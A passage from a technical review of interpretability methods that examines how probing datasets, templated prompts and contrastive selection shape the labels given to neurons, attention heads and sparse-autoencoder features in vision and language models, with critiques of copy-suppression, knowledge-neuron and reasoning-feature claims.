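Another experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues comes close to changing only the pictures. They used TCAV, which finds a direction in the network for a given concept by training a linear classifier to tell pictures that contain the concept from pictures that do not. They did this for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both collections. The classifiers worked well within each collection, but the directions learned from the two collections for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. For "rock" it was −0.02. The cosine similarity of two random directions in this 512-dimensional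 space is typically about 0.04 above or below zero, so the pairs were only slightly more alike than chance. Part of the difference between the directions may be noise, since many directions can separate the same pictures. Comparing directions learned from separate halves of one collection would have shown how much.

The same word can also refer to different kinds of pictures in different datasets. Bedroom pictures in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little of the room, while those in ADE20K show the whole bedroom. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal pictures, compared with 0.5% in ADE20K.

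The picture collection can also be entirely unsuitable for the network. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) studied a network that identifies bird species. They used a later form of Network Dissection in which a label can combine up to three concepts and each neuron gets a separate label for each of five activation ranges. When they used ADE20K, the labels for the highest range included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with an IoU of 0.22. The method marks the top activations in whatever collection it is given, so it can produce a label even when the pictures contain nothing the network learned to recognise.

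A hundred participants then rated the labels from 1 to 5. For matching the highlighted regions, labels from ADE20K scored 3.17 and labels based on bird pictures scored 3.32. For relevance to the network's task, the ADE20K labels scored 1.51 and the bird-based labels 4.30. A label can therefore describe the highlighted regions fairly well but give almost no information about what the neuron does in a bird classifier.

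La Rosa and Gilpin also changed the list of concepts while keeping the pictures the same. One neuron seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, but ADE20K had no such concepts, so its label consisted of terms like "trade name" and "brand name". They added the missing concepts and used a segmentation model, which finds named objects in pictures, to locate them. The label then included the new concepts, and the IoU rose from 0.093. This is a single example, but only the list can explain the change. Bau and colleagues had warned that a neuron scores poorly if its concept is missing from Broden.

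In some cases the missing concept may have no name. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument by Cammarata (2026) that InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron detects one shape that cats and cars share. If he is right, the neuron has a single meaning, but any list of ordinary object names will make it look as if it had several. The same could be true of some of the seven "pool table" neurons.

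A neuron's label can change even when the pictures and concepts stay the same. When La Rosa and Gilpin replaced ADE20K's human annotations with those of a segmentation model, the two versions shared 86% of their labels in the lowest activation range but 56% in the highest. Some disagreements were minor, such as "CD player" and "video player". Still, differences in annotation probably account for some of the changes between ADE20K and Pascal.

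A neuron's label also depends on chance, because a few unusual pictures can decide between two concepts with similar scores. Yan and colleagues measure this by *bootstrapping*. They draw 100 new collections from the original one, with some pictures repeated and others missing, and label the neuron again on each, which gives a set of likely labels. Their guarantee that this set contains the right concept assumes that the concept is on the list of candidates and scores clearly higher than every other. More importantly, bootstrapping doesn't show how the label would change with a different dataset, because all 100 collections contain the same kind of pictures. Neuron 239 could be labelled "pool table" on every resample of ADE20K and "horse" on every resample of Pascal.

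ADE20K and Pascal differ in their pictures, concepts and annotations, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed to the 60 or 69 changed labels. Using one segmentation model to find the same list of concepts in both collections would isolate the effect of the pictures.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a collection that resembles the network's training pictures. They measured resemblance by retraining only the network's last layer on each collection to reproduce the original network's predictions. For the scene classifier, the retrained version agreed with the original on 75.7% of ADE20K pictures and 63.7% of Pascal pictures, compared with 89.3% for a bird classifier and a collection of similar bird photographs. ADE20K is therefore the better choice for the scene classifier, but still a rather poor match.

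They also recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes they explain, and at most 32 per explanation, since participants recognised fewer of them as the number grew. They acknowledge that few annotated collections exist and that they tested Network Dissection on only one network. A collection that resembles the training pictures should show what a neuron does in ordinary use, but it cannot show how the neuron responds to unfamiliar images.

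### Image classes left out of SAE training

Using SAEs on image models involves another choice of pictures, because an SAE learns its dictionary of features from a collection of images. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, using the ten classes of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. They then trained new SAEs without images of tench, a freshwater fish that is one of the ten classes, and looked for features that could still detect it. They tested both single features and combinations, counting a combination as detecting a tench only when all its features were active.

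They scored the results with F1, which combines *precision*, the share of detections that are correct, and *recall*, the share of tench images detected. With tench in the training pictures, a single feature of a TopK SAE reached an F1 of 0.98. Without tench, the best combination reached 0.80. For ReLU SAEs, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74. Scores for the other nine classes hardly changed.

The SAE therefore lost its dedicated tench feature, but features learned from other classes could partly replace it. If a researcher labelled those features using only the nine training classes, no label could mention tench, even though the features together detect many tench images. Zhang and colleagues used labelled tench images to find the combination, so the result does not mean that an SAE would reveal an unknown class by itself. Tench is also the easiest of the ten classes to separate from the rest,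 and the substitution might work less well for a harder class.

A feature that stays off on unfamiliar images avoids false alarms on them, but so would a feature that never fired. To detect a concept reliably, a feature must also fire on unfamiliar examples of that concept. The ReLU combination for the held-out tench had a precision of 0.94 but a recall of only 0.61, so it was usually right when it fired but missed 39% of the tench images.

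The results also depend on which unfamiliar inputs are tested. In another test, Zhang and colleagues generated artificial activation vectors with realistic lengths and angles to the average vector, but otherwise random directions. When these made up a fifth of the data, only 2.2% of them activated the features selected for an Imagenette class. Such vectors may be easy to reject, because a random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly at right angles to almost any feature's direction. A real image of a similar-looking fish would be a harder test. SAE training does not ensure that a feature's boundary is correct for inputs unlike the training data.

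Rejecting unfamiliar inputs can make detection worse on familiar ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave the artificial vectors more weight in selecting features, the error on real Imagenette images rose from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU SAEs and from 0.019 to 0.049 for TopK SAEs.

Using SAE features can lower classification accuracy on real pictures in an unfamiliar style, even when the classes stay the same. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ImageNet activations from three image models and used the features to classify pictures. With DINOv2, an earlier model in the same series as DINOv3, using the features raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 83.2% to 83.8%, but lowered it from 75.2% to 66.3% on paintings, cartoons and sculptures of ImageNet classes. Accuracy on these artworks also fell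 with the other two models. On pencil sketches, however, accuracy rose slightly with DINOv2. Because the classifier uses the whole dictionary, a researcher cannot tell from these figures which features failed on the artworks, or whether any particular label stopped being true.

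## Attention heads and neurons named from templated prompts

Sentences and photographs collected for other purposes differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell what a unit is responding to. Many researchers who study language models therefore write their own corpus. They take a *template*, a sentence with a few blanks, and fill the blanks with different names, places or facts to make hundreds or thousands of prompts.

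The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Its prompts had the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers wrote 15 templates and filled them with 100 English first names and a short list of common places and objects. Each of these words was a single token, so the parts of the sentence stayed at the same positions within a template. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task, partly because a one-token answer is easy to score and because the names, places, objects and sentence structure vary in a controlled way.

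The drawback of templated prompts is that they all share the same structure. For example, a component that lowers the probability of people's names in sentences about giving would look the same as one that lowers the probability of any word the model is about to repeat, because in these prompts that word is always a name. An ordinary corpus may contain text that distinguishes the two, though that text may fall outside the top-activating examples. A templated corpus contains no such text, so generating more prompts from the same templates doesn't help.

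### Head L10H7 on sentences about giving

At each token, an attention head gives every token so far a weight, called *attention*, and adds information from the tokens with high weights to the current token's vector. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, both numbered from 0, and L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10.

Wang and colleagues looked for heads that directly affect the answer. For each prompt, they made a control prompt with three unrelated names, which has no correct answer. They then replaced a head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on the control prompt and measured the change in the *logit difference*, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The logit difference averaged 3.56.

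Replacing head L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 made the difference fall sharply. These heads attend to the correct name and copy it to the output, so the group called them "name movers". Replacing L10H7 or L11H10 made the difference rise. These heads also attend to names but lower those names' logits, so the group called them "negative name movers".

The group also checked the label against the heads' weights by calculating what each head would output if it attended entirely to one name. For the negative name movers, that name was among the five most strongly lowered tokens in 98% of samples, compared with 12% for an average head. This check doesn't depend on the sentence, but it used only names, so it could not show whether the heads do the same to other words. Wang and colleagues mentioned early signs that heads work against the correct answer on other tasks. The label also doesn't explain why L10H7's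 effect on the logit difference changed from negative to positive when they removed all three name movers.

### Copy suppression on ordinary web text

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied L10H7 on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of the web pages used to train GPT-2. They concluded that its main role has nothing to do with names in particular. The mechanism has three steps:

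1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they favour a second "love".
2. L10H7 attends to the earlier appearance of the predicted token.
3. It lowers that token's logit, which leaves more probability for other words, such as "war".

On the templated prompts, the name movers predict "Mary", so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that prediction. The original label describes a special case of the general mechanism. Copy suppression also helps explain the odd result from removing the name movers. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to L10H7 with the output those heads give on prompts with unrelated names, L10H7 attended almost equally to the two names. Without a strong prediction of "Mary", copy suppression would not make the head suppress "Mary" much more than "John".

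The group examined the 5% of predictions on which L10H7 had the greatest effect. These accounted for half of the head's total benefit to the model, and 80% of a sample from them met the criteria for copy suppression. These are the strongest examples, so they are weak evidence about the rest. The group also studied the weights across GPT-2's whole vocabulary. For 85% of the vocabulary, if L10H7 attends to a token, that token is among the ten it lowers most. When the model is predicting a token, the head's attention score is highest for that same token in 96% of cases. The weights calculation simplifies what happens in real text, but it covers many words that never occurred in the templates. L10H7 also lowered the expected next token in repeated sequences of random tokens, which contain no sentences about giving.

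To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues compared two altered versions of GPT-2. In one, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average. In the other, they kept only the parts that fit copy suppression. At each position, they kept the contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly, and only the part of each contribution that lowered the logit of its own token. They then calculated

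$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{suppression kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head removed}}}$$

Each $\overline{D}$ is an average KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones and is zero when they are identical. The result was 76.9%, meaning that keeping copy suppression prevented 76.9% of the change that removing the head would have caused. This is not the percentage of tokens on which L10H7 performs copy suppression.

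The figure depends heavily on the measure and on how much of the mechanism the test has to reproduce:

| Test of copy suppression | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's predictions (KL divergence) | 76.9% |
| Average change in loss | 82% |
| Average size of the change in loss, ignoring its direction | 45% |
| KL divergence, with attention recalculated from the predicted token alone | 25% |
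| The same, after adding related words and fitting adjustments for each token | 61% |

The 76.9% test uses the head's real attention and only filters it, so it doesn't test whether copy suppression predicts how strongly the head attends to a token. The last two rows test this, and the results are weaker. Many other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50% on the 76.9% test, although L10H7 scored highest. These scores make L10H7's result less impressive, much as the random directions did for the result on neuron 221 in BERT. The evidence that L10H7 suppresses more than names is still strong, because it comes from web text, random tokens and the weights, but the precise share of the head's behaviour that copy suppression explains is much less certain.

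### Neurons named after facts

Researchers have also used templates to name individual neurons after facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the MLP neurons that BERT uses to express a fact, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. They gave BERT fill-in-the-blank prompts like "The capital of Ireland is __" and scored each neuron by its effect on the answer. If $P_x(w)$ is the probability of "Dublin" on prompt $x$ when the neuron's activation is $w$, and $\bar{w}$ is its normal activation, the score is

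$$\text{Attr} = \bar{w}\int_0^1 P_x'(\alpha\bar{w})\,d\alpha = P_x(\bar{w}) - P_x(0)$$

The integral adds up the changes in probability as the activation rises from zero to its normal value, so it equals how much BERT's probability would fall if the neuron were switched off. Unlike a list of top-activating examples, the score measures the neuron's effect on the output.

Dai and colleagues recognised that a single prompt could pick out neurons that respond to its wording. They used almost nine templates per type of fact on average and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left about four "knowledge neurons" per fact. Setting these to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Some of the 29% drop is expected because Dai and colleagues selected neurons whose removal lowers that probability.

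A more independent test used text from the web. For example, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 on texts that mentioned both Ireland and Dublin, with the answer hidden, but only 0.019 on texts found by searching for Ireland alone, with a random word hidden.

Varying the template only rules out explanations that depend on what differs between templates. Every prompt about this fact mentions Ireland and has "Dublin" as its answer, so a neuron that makes "Dublin" more likely near "Ireland" and "capital" could pass the filter. The web test does not fully exclude this either, because the published texts that most activate the neurons for Dublin both contain the word "capital". The neurons could be responding to that word rather than to the fact.

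In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the incorrect "Carl cures that horses". The search found one neuron in BERT for the plural words "these" and "those", and another for most cases of "this" and "that". Switching off the plural neuron also made words like "several" and "both" less likely, so its role extended beyond the words used to find it.

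But switching it off also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often comes before a plural noun but does not require one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Switching off the neurons found for agreement also had a limited effect, changing BERT's choice in at most 5.2% of sentence pairs.

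Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing MLP weights instead of switching off neurons. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave Rome as the capital of Canada, but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They argued that MLPs store patterns of word use, not knowledge.

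How much this counts against knowledge neurons depends partly on what one means by knowledge. A model might store the two directions of a fact separately, in which case the failed reversal would show only that the edit was incomplete. The grammar experiment is harder to dismiss because it used Dai and colleagues' own search method. If that method also finds a few influential neurons when the task involves no facts, finding such neurons for a fact is weak evidence that they store knowledge. Researchers still use the term, however. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) looks for such neurons in models that also process images.

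### Whether roles carry over to other templates

The studies of L10H7 and knowledge neurons moved from templates to different text or tasks, but a component's role can change even between two versions of one template. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) returned to the sentences about giving and varied both the wording and the order of the names. They then traced the *circuit* for each prompt, meaning the components and connections that produce the answer. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into two clear groups by whether the correct name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits grouped by wording instead.

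The name mover L9H9 copied the correct name in both name orders, but it received very different signals from earlier components. When the correct name came second, four heads marked it with a signal that the group's automated labels describe as "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, the signals were more general cues about sentence structure. The label "name mover" therefore held for both orders, but the explanation of how the head finds the name depended on the order. Wang and colleagues had averaged over both orders, which would hide this difference. The signal labels are tentative, since a language model wrote them and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the test for having a meaningful label.

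Differences between templates can be even larger when researchers compare connections instead of heads. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traced circuits for 1,000 prompts on which GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups, a pattern that random variation between prompts would not produce.

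Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. This result doesn't establish that, since new templates might fall into the same two groups. But it does mean that a component found with one template needs testing on others before anyone names it after the whole task.

A component can also appear in the circuit for every task tested without doing anything specific to any of them. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a 2026 study of circuit consistency, three heads in Llama-3.2-3B belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. One of them, L4H10, placed 76% of its attention on the beginning-of-text token, a common default pattern known as an attention sink. Someone who had studied only one of the tasks might have named the head after that task.

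An attention head sometimes plays the same role on new prompts but with a different strength. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) used prompts containing twelve examples to fit the constants in a formula for how much attention certain heads give to relevant examples. The formula correctly predicted attention on a new type of prompt in two model families but failed on longer prompts. Each head divided a roughly fixed amount of attention among the relevant examples, so each example received less when there were more of them.

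### Changing one thing at a time

Templates remain useful because they let researchers change one part of the input while keeping the rest fixed. For example, Wang and colleagues wanted to know how the name movers avoid copying the repeated name, "John". Earlier heads might pass along which name is repeated or where in the sentence it first appeared. In ordinary text, the repeated name and its position usually change together.

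The group separated the two by making prompts that swapped the positions of the names, changed the names themselves, or did both. They inserted the earlier heads' outputs from these altered prompts while the model processed the original prompt, and measured the logit difference:

| Information about the repeated name | Original position | Swapped position |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
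| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

If $p$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows from top to bottom, the results are close to

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself on these prompts. This would be very hard to learn by searching web text for sentences that differ in only one of these ways.

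A controlled change can also show where an explanation fails. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, GPT-2 small assigned the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. This kind of control is harder when researchers choose SAE features by contrasting two whole datasets, which may differ in much more than the property of interest.

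## Features selected on a single task dataset: answerability and reasoning

Researchers often start with a property, such as whether a question can be answered, and look for the SAE feature that represents it. In *selection by contrast*, they collect texts that have the property and texts that lack it, measure every feature's activation on both sets, and rank the features by how well they separate the two. They name the top-ranked feature after the property. The dataset matters more here than when a researcher labels a feature she has already chosen, because it also determines which feature gets the label.

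Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, describe a typical version. They take a feature's highest activation in each text and compute Cohen's *d*:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{with}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{without}}}{s_i}$$

The numerator is the difference between the feature's average activations on texts with and without the property, and $s_i$ is the typical spread of its activations within the two sets. A high *d* shows that the feature's activation is associated with some difference between the sets, but not which one. Suppose a feature fires only on the word "wait", always at the same strength. If the word appears in 30% of the reasoning texts and 2% of the others, the feature's *d* is 0.83. In Ma and colleagues' main experiments, the 100 best features for reasoning had an average *d* of between about 0.7 and 1.0.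 A detector for one fairly common word could therefore look like a strong candidate for a "reasoning feature".

Two sets of texts usually differ in many ways. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 pieces of model-written reasoning that received a high reward during training with 1,000 that received a low one. They trained an SAE on both sets and found features that distinguished the two. But the high-reward texts had a median length of 1,211 words, versus 453 for the others, and 99% of them contained a boxed final answer, versus 69%. A simple classifier using only the words of the texts reached an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The group concluded that the features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete rather than whether the reasoning was good.

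### Answerability on five datasets

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether a selected feature still works when the dataset changes. They used 131,000-feature SAEs for an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 and looked for features that show whether a question can be answered. They selected these features using 2,000 items from SQuAD, a collection of passages and questions in which some passages don't contain the answer. For each feature, they took the activation on the last token of the prompt and fitted a scale and an offset to turn it into a prediction. They also trained a linear probe, a linear classifier on the model's whole activation vector.

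On other SQuAD questions, the best features were right about 80% of the time and the probe about 90%. The probe had an advantage, since it has many more weights to fit to the data. On four other datasets, neither method was reliably better. These are the results at layer 31:

| Dataset | What makes an item unanswerable | Transfer from SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| IDK | a short passage lacks the detail asked for | a few features match the probe |
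| BoolQ | a yes/no question comes with the wrong passage | the features do poorly |
| Equations | a formula contains a variable with no given value | several features and the probe do well |
| Celebrities | the question asks the age of an invented person | a few features do well, but the probe does poorly |

Transfer was generally worse at layer 20, and nearly all the selected features failed on the celebrity questions. But when Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found features in the same layer that worked well on BoolQ, the equations and the celebrity questions. The SAE therefore had useful features for these datasets that selection on SQuAD had missed.

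These other features are unlikely to have done well by luck. The best feature on each dataset was more than 80% accurate. Even on the celebrity set, which has only 600 questions, the best of 131,000 random guessers would be right only about 59% of the time.

It's less clear that the features represent answerability. In the celebrity set, the answerable questions are about famous actors and the unanswerable ones are about invented people. A feature for famous names would separate the two even if it had nothing to do with whether a question has an answer. Someone who searched only this dataset could call that feature an "answerability feature", with much the same evidence as someone who had searched only SQuAD.

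Heindrich and colleagues suggest that SAE training may be poorly suited to complex concepts and may split them into several features. If so, combining features might help, so they tried groups of up to five. These were more accurate than the best single feature on SQuAD, but not on the other datasets. Answerability could still be split across features, because a search on SQuAD would find only the parts that are useful there. But the results would look similar if Gemma 2 had no general feature for answerability and instead used different cues for different kinds of question.

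The group also repeated the selection on 2,000 BoolQ items, and transfer became considerably worse. The dataset's makers created its unanswerable items by pairing questions with passages from similar items, so it contains only one kind of unanswerable question, and a larger sample of the same kind would not fix this.

Heindrich and colleagues wrote five alternatives to their SQuAD template, such as "Please read this passage and respond to the query that follows", and found that the change in wording had little effect on the features or the probe. In the work on templated prompts, by contrast, a new wording could change the circuit a model used. The five SQuAD templates all used the same kind of passage and question, so a feature that works across them may still fail on a new dataset.

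The study covers one family of models. The researchers also tried some SAEs for Llama 3 but found no feature that predicted answerability well enough even on the original data. Their search methods were simple, and a better search might find a feature that works on all five datasets. But their results show that high accuracy on one dataset is not enough to identify such a feature.

### Why sparsity can favour surface cues

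Ma and colleagues asked whether features selected for reasoning respond to the reasoning or to the words that often accompany it. They first gave a mathematical argument for expecting the words. Suppose that the model's activation vector on reasoning text is

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction for a recurring cue, such as "wait", which is always present with strength $a$. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ represents everything else about the reasoning, which varies from text to text. It is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, so its component along each has a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$.

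In this setting, the SAE's penalty on feature activations reduces the size of every component by $\lambda/2$ and sets any component smaller than that to zero. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are both 1, that there are 100 other directions, and that $\lambda/2$ is 0.2. The cue keeps 0.8 of its strength, or 64% of its squared length. The other components have a typical size of 0.1, so about 95% of them disappear, and about 1% of their combined squared length remains. Although the SAE has a direction for every part of the reasoning, it uses almost none of them. Ma and colleagues proved a similar result for TopK SAEs.

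This argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction. If a model used the same direction whenever it abandoned one approach and tried another, an SAE could represent that switch as sparsely as it represents "wait". The argument explains why contrast might select surface cues, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

### Adding cue words to ordinary text

Ma and colleagues' main experiments took reasoning text from s1K, a set of 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked reasoning, and from General Inquiry, which covers many subjects. Their non-reasoning text came from the Pile. They studied three layers each of Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, and one layer of a Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each layer and reasoning dataset, they selected the 100 features with the highest *d*, which gave 14 lists of candidates.

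The choice of reasoning dataset greatly changed which features were selected. In the Gemma 3 models, the s1K and General Inquiry lists for the same layer shared only 11 to 32 of their 100 features. Two random lists would share about one at most, so the datasets have something in common. Still, a researcher who used s1K would have labeled a mostly different set of features as "reasoning features" than one who used General Inquiry.

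To test a candidate, the group found the tokens that most activated it in the reasoning texts. They inserted three of these tokens into 500 ordinary passages of 64 tokens, either at the start, throughout the passage, or in place of other words. They also tried inserting short phrases. They then used Cohen's *d* to compare the feature's activations with those on 500 unaltered passages, and classified the feature by the insertion method that had the strongest effect. The table pools the 14 lists:

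| Effect of the inserted tokens | Cohen's *d* | Share of candidates | Range across lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% | 23–66% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 6–16% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 14–25% |
| Negligible | below 0.2 | 26% | 10–55% |

Ma and colleagues report that inserted tokens activated 45–90% of the features in each list, counting small effects. In the older Gemma 2 models, 43–56% of the candidates showed some effect, usually a small one. How much a candidate depends on individual words therefore varies considerably between models.

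For layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B with s1K, the group also published activation values. The candidates' mean activation rose from 417 on ordinary text to 550 with the inserted tokens, close to the 558 on reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. The similar means probably reflect a minority of very active features. For a typical candidate, the inserted tokens produced only part of the activation seen on reasoning text.

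### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues used a different test for candidates that barely responded to inserted tokens, taking up to 20 from each list. They showed Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, the tokens and examples that activated a feature most strongly and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of text. The first matched the guess but contained no reasoning, and it counted as a counterexample if the feature reached at least half its highest activation on reasoning text. The second paraphrased reasoning that had activated the feature, and it counted as a counterexample if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini could revise its guess and try again up to ten times.

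The group set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It had to fire reliably on reasoning about many subjects, stay off when other text used the same phrases, and keep firing when a paraphrase preserved the reasoning. None of the 248 features tested this way met them, and Gemini classified 236 with high confidence as false leads. Another 117 candidates from Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma 2 models failed.

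One feature in Gemma 3 4B fired on a text about multiplying 63 by 400 in two steps and on instructions for wrapping china plates "separately" and cups "individually". Gemini's explanation was that the feature detects language about handling the parts of a task one at a time, whether or not the task involves reasoning. Another feature fired on first-person plans and on a description of hikers who "first need to navigate the steep ridge". "Reasoning" seems too broad a label for these features, because they respond to a way of describing steps.

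Some of the paraphrases are less convincing. In one original text, the writer says she first needed to consider the current state of AI research, then thought about which areas had progressed most. The paraphrase keeps only her conclusion, that generative AI is advancing quickly, so a feature that tracked deliberation should also turn off. The first version of the study, from January 2026, used newly written reasoning texts instead of paraphrases. Paraphrases of texts that activated the feature are a fairer test, but only if they preserve the reasoning.

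Gemini also wrote the counterexamples and judged the results, and there is no agreed example of a genuine reasoning feature to test whether the procedure would recognise one. The conditions are also strict: a feature that represented only arithmetic would fail because it would not fire on reasoning about other subjects. The finding that no features met the conditions is therefore good evidence against labelling them "reasoning" features in general, but weaker evidence that none of them represents any part of reasoning.

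Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to individual features selected by contrast. They allow that some features may respond both to a cue and to an aspect of reasoning, or that a model may spread its reasoning over many features. The short passages may also have favoured features that respond to cues. According to an appendix, the group truncated each text to 64 tokens, which in a long piece of reasoning might include little more than an opening like "I need to figure out".

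### Evidence for reasoning features

Some researchers have claimed to find reasoning features. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) observed that reasoning models often use words that people use when they think aloud. They proposed that these words mark moments of reasoning inside the model, and created a measure called ReasonScore to find the features active at those moments. Because the method uses these words to select features, it could find features that detect the words just as easily as features involved in the reasoning, even if the words do mark such moments.

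Ma and colleagues included Galichin and colleagues' SAE in their main experiments, and none of the 40 features they tested with counterexamples passed. But they selected those features by Cohen's *d* rather than ReasonScore, so the result does not directly refute the earlier claim.

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein offer causal evidence. They ran two Pythia models on school mathematics problems, with and without a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Copying a small set of features from the step-by-step run into the plain run significantly raised the log-probability that the 2.8-billion-parameter model assigned to the answer, but had no reliable effect on the 70-million-parameter model. The features can therefore affect the larger model's answer, which a difference in activation alone would not show. But Ma and colleagues point out that a feature for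 a cue word can also change a model's behaviour. In earlier work by other researchers, adding "wait" when a model was about to stop thinking raised its accuracy on mathematics problems. An effect on the answer therefore doesn't show whether a feature represents reasoning or a cue word.

Ma and colleagues also amplified three of their own candidate features in Gemma 3 12B. None improved accuracy on either of two reasoning benchmarks, and one lowered it from 37.9% to 13.6% on a set of science questions. They did not consider changes in accuracy strong evidence of what a feature represents, because simple changes in wording can raise scores on these benchmarks without engaging any reasoning mechanism.

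Reasoning may be easier to find in longer stretches of text. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and two others on the activations of single tokens. All used the same model and the same billion tokens from the Pile. After they removed cue words from the test texts, the passage-level SAE still detected 66% of the cases where the writer switched approaches, while the token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5%. Because all the SAEs were trained on the same text, missing examples can't explain why the token-level SAEs failed. The 66% figure covers only texts with a change of approach, so it doesn't show how often the SAE gave a false alarm.

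*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) also uses longer units. It reports that a classifier given the features of a whole reasoning step predicted whether the step was correct, improving on always guessing the more common answer by at least 10%. The classifier combined many features, so this result fits Ma and colleagues' suggestion that information about reasoning may be distributed.

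### A coffee feature that needs "cup of"

A feature's activation can also depend on surrounding words that its label doesn't mention. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B with labels written by a language model. One, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", did not fire on the word "coffee" alone. It fired mainly on words that followed "cup of" or "drank", including "poison".

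The label describes what people usually drink but omits the words needed to activate the feature. This is an easy mistake to make from top-activating examples. If most of them mention a cup of coffee, they don't show whether "coffee" or "cup of" matters more. Testing "coffee" without "cup of", and then "cup of poison", would show the effect of each.

Ronge and colleagues found other labels that were too narrow. A feature labelled as referring to hazards and influential experiences fired on "exposure" even in a text about camera settings. One labelled "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin", apparently because both words begin with the token "coff". But another coffee feature behaved much as its label suggested, firing on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, with or without other words around them. The researchers chose these examples by hand to illustrate possible failures,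 so the study cannot show how common such mistakes are.

The choice of test texts also affected the group's comparison of five coffee-related features from one layer. For each feature, the group chose ten terms that fitted its label and measured how strongly all five features responded to them. Only two features responded more strongly to their own terms than the other four did. The group concluded that the labels do not reliably distinguish the features. That may be right, but the test was unsuitable for the feature that depends on "cup of". Its terms included "Pinot Noir" and "Cold brew" without those words before them, so the feature was likely to respond weakly even if it does respond to drinks in ordinary sentences.

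## Feature labels tested in English, Russian and Serbian

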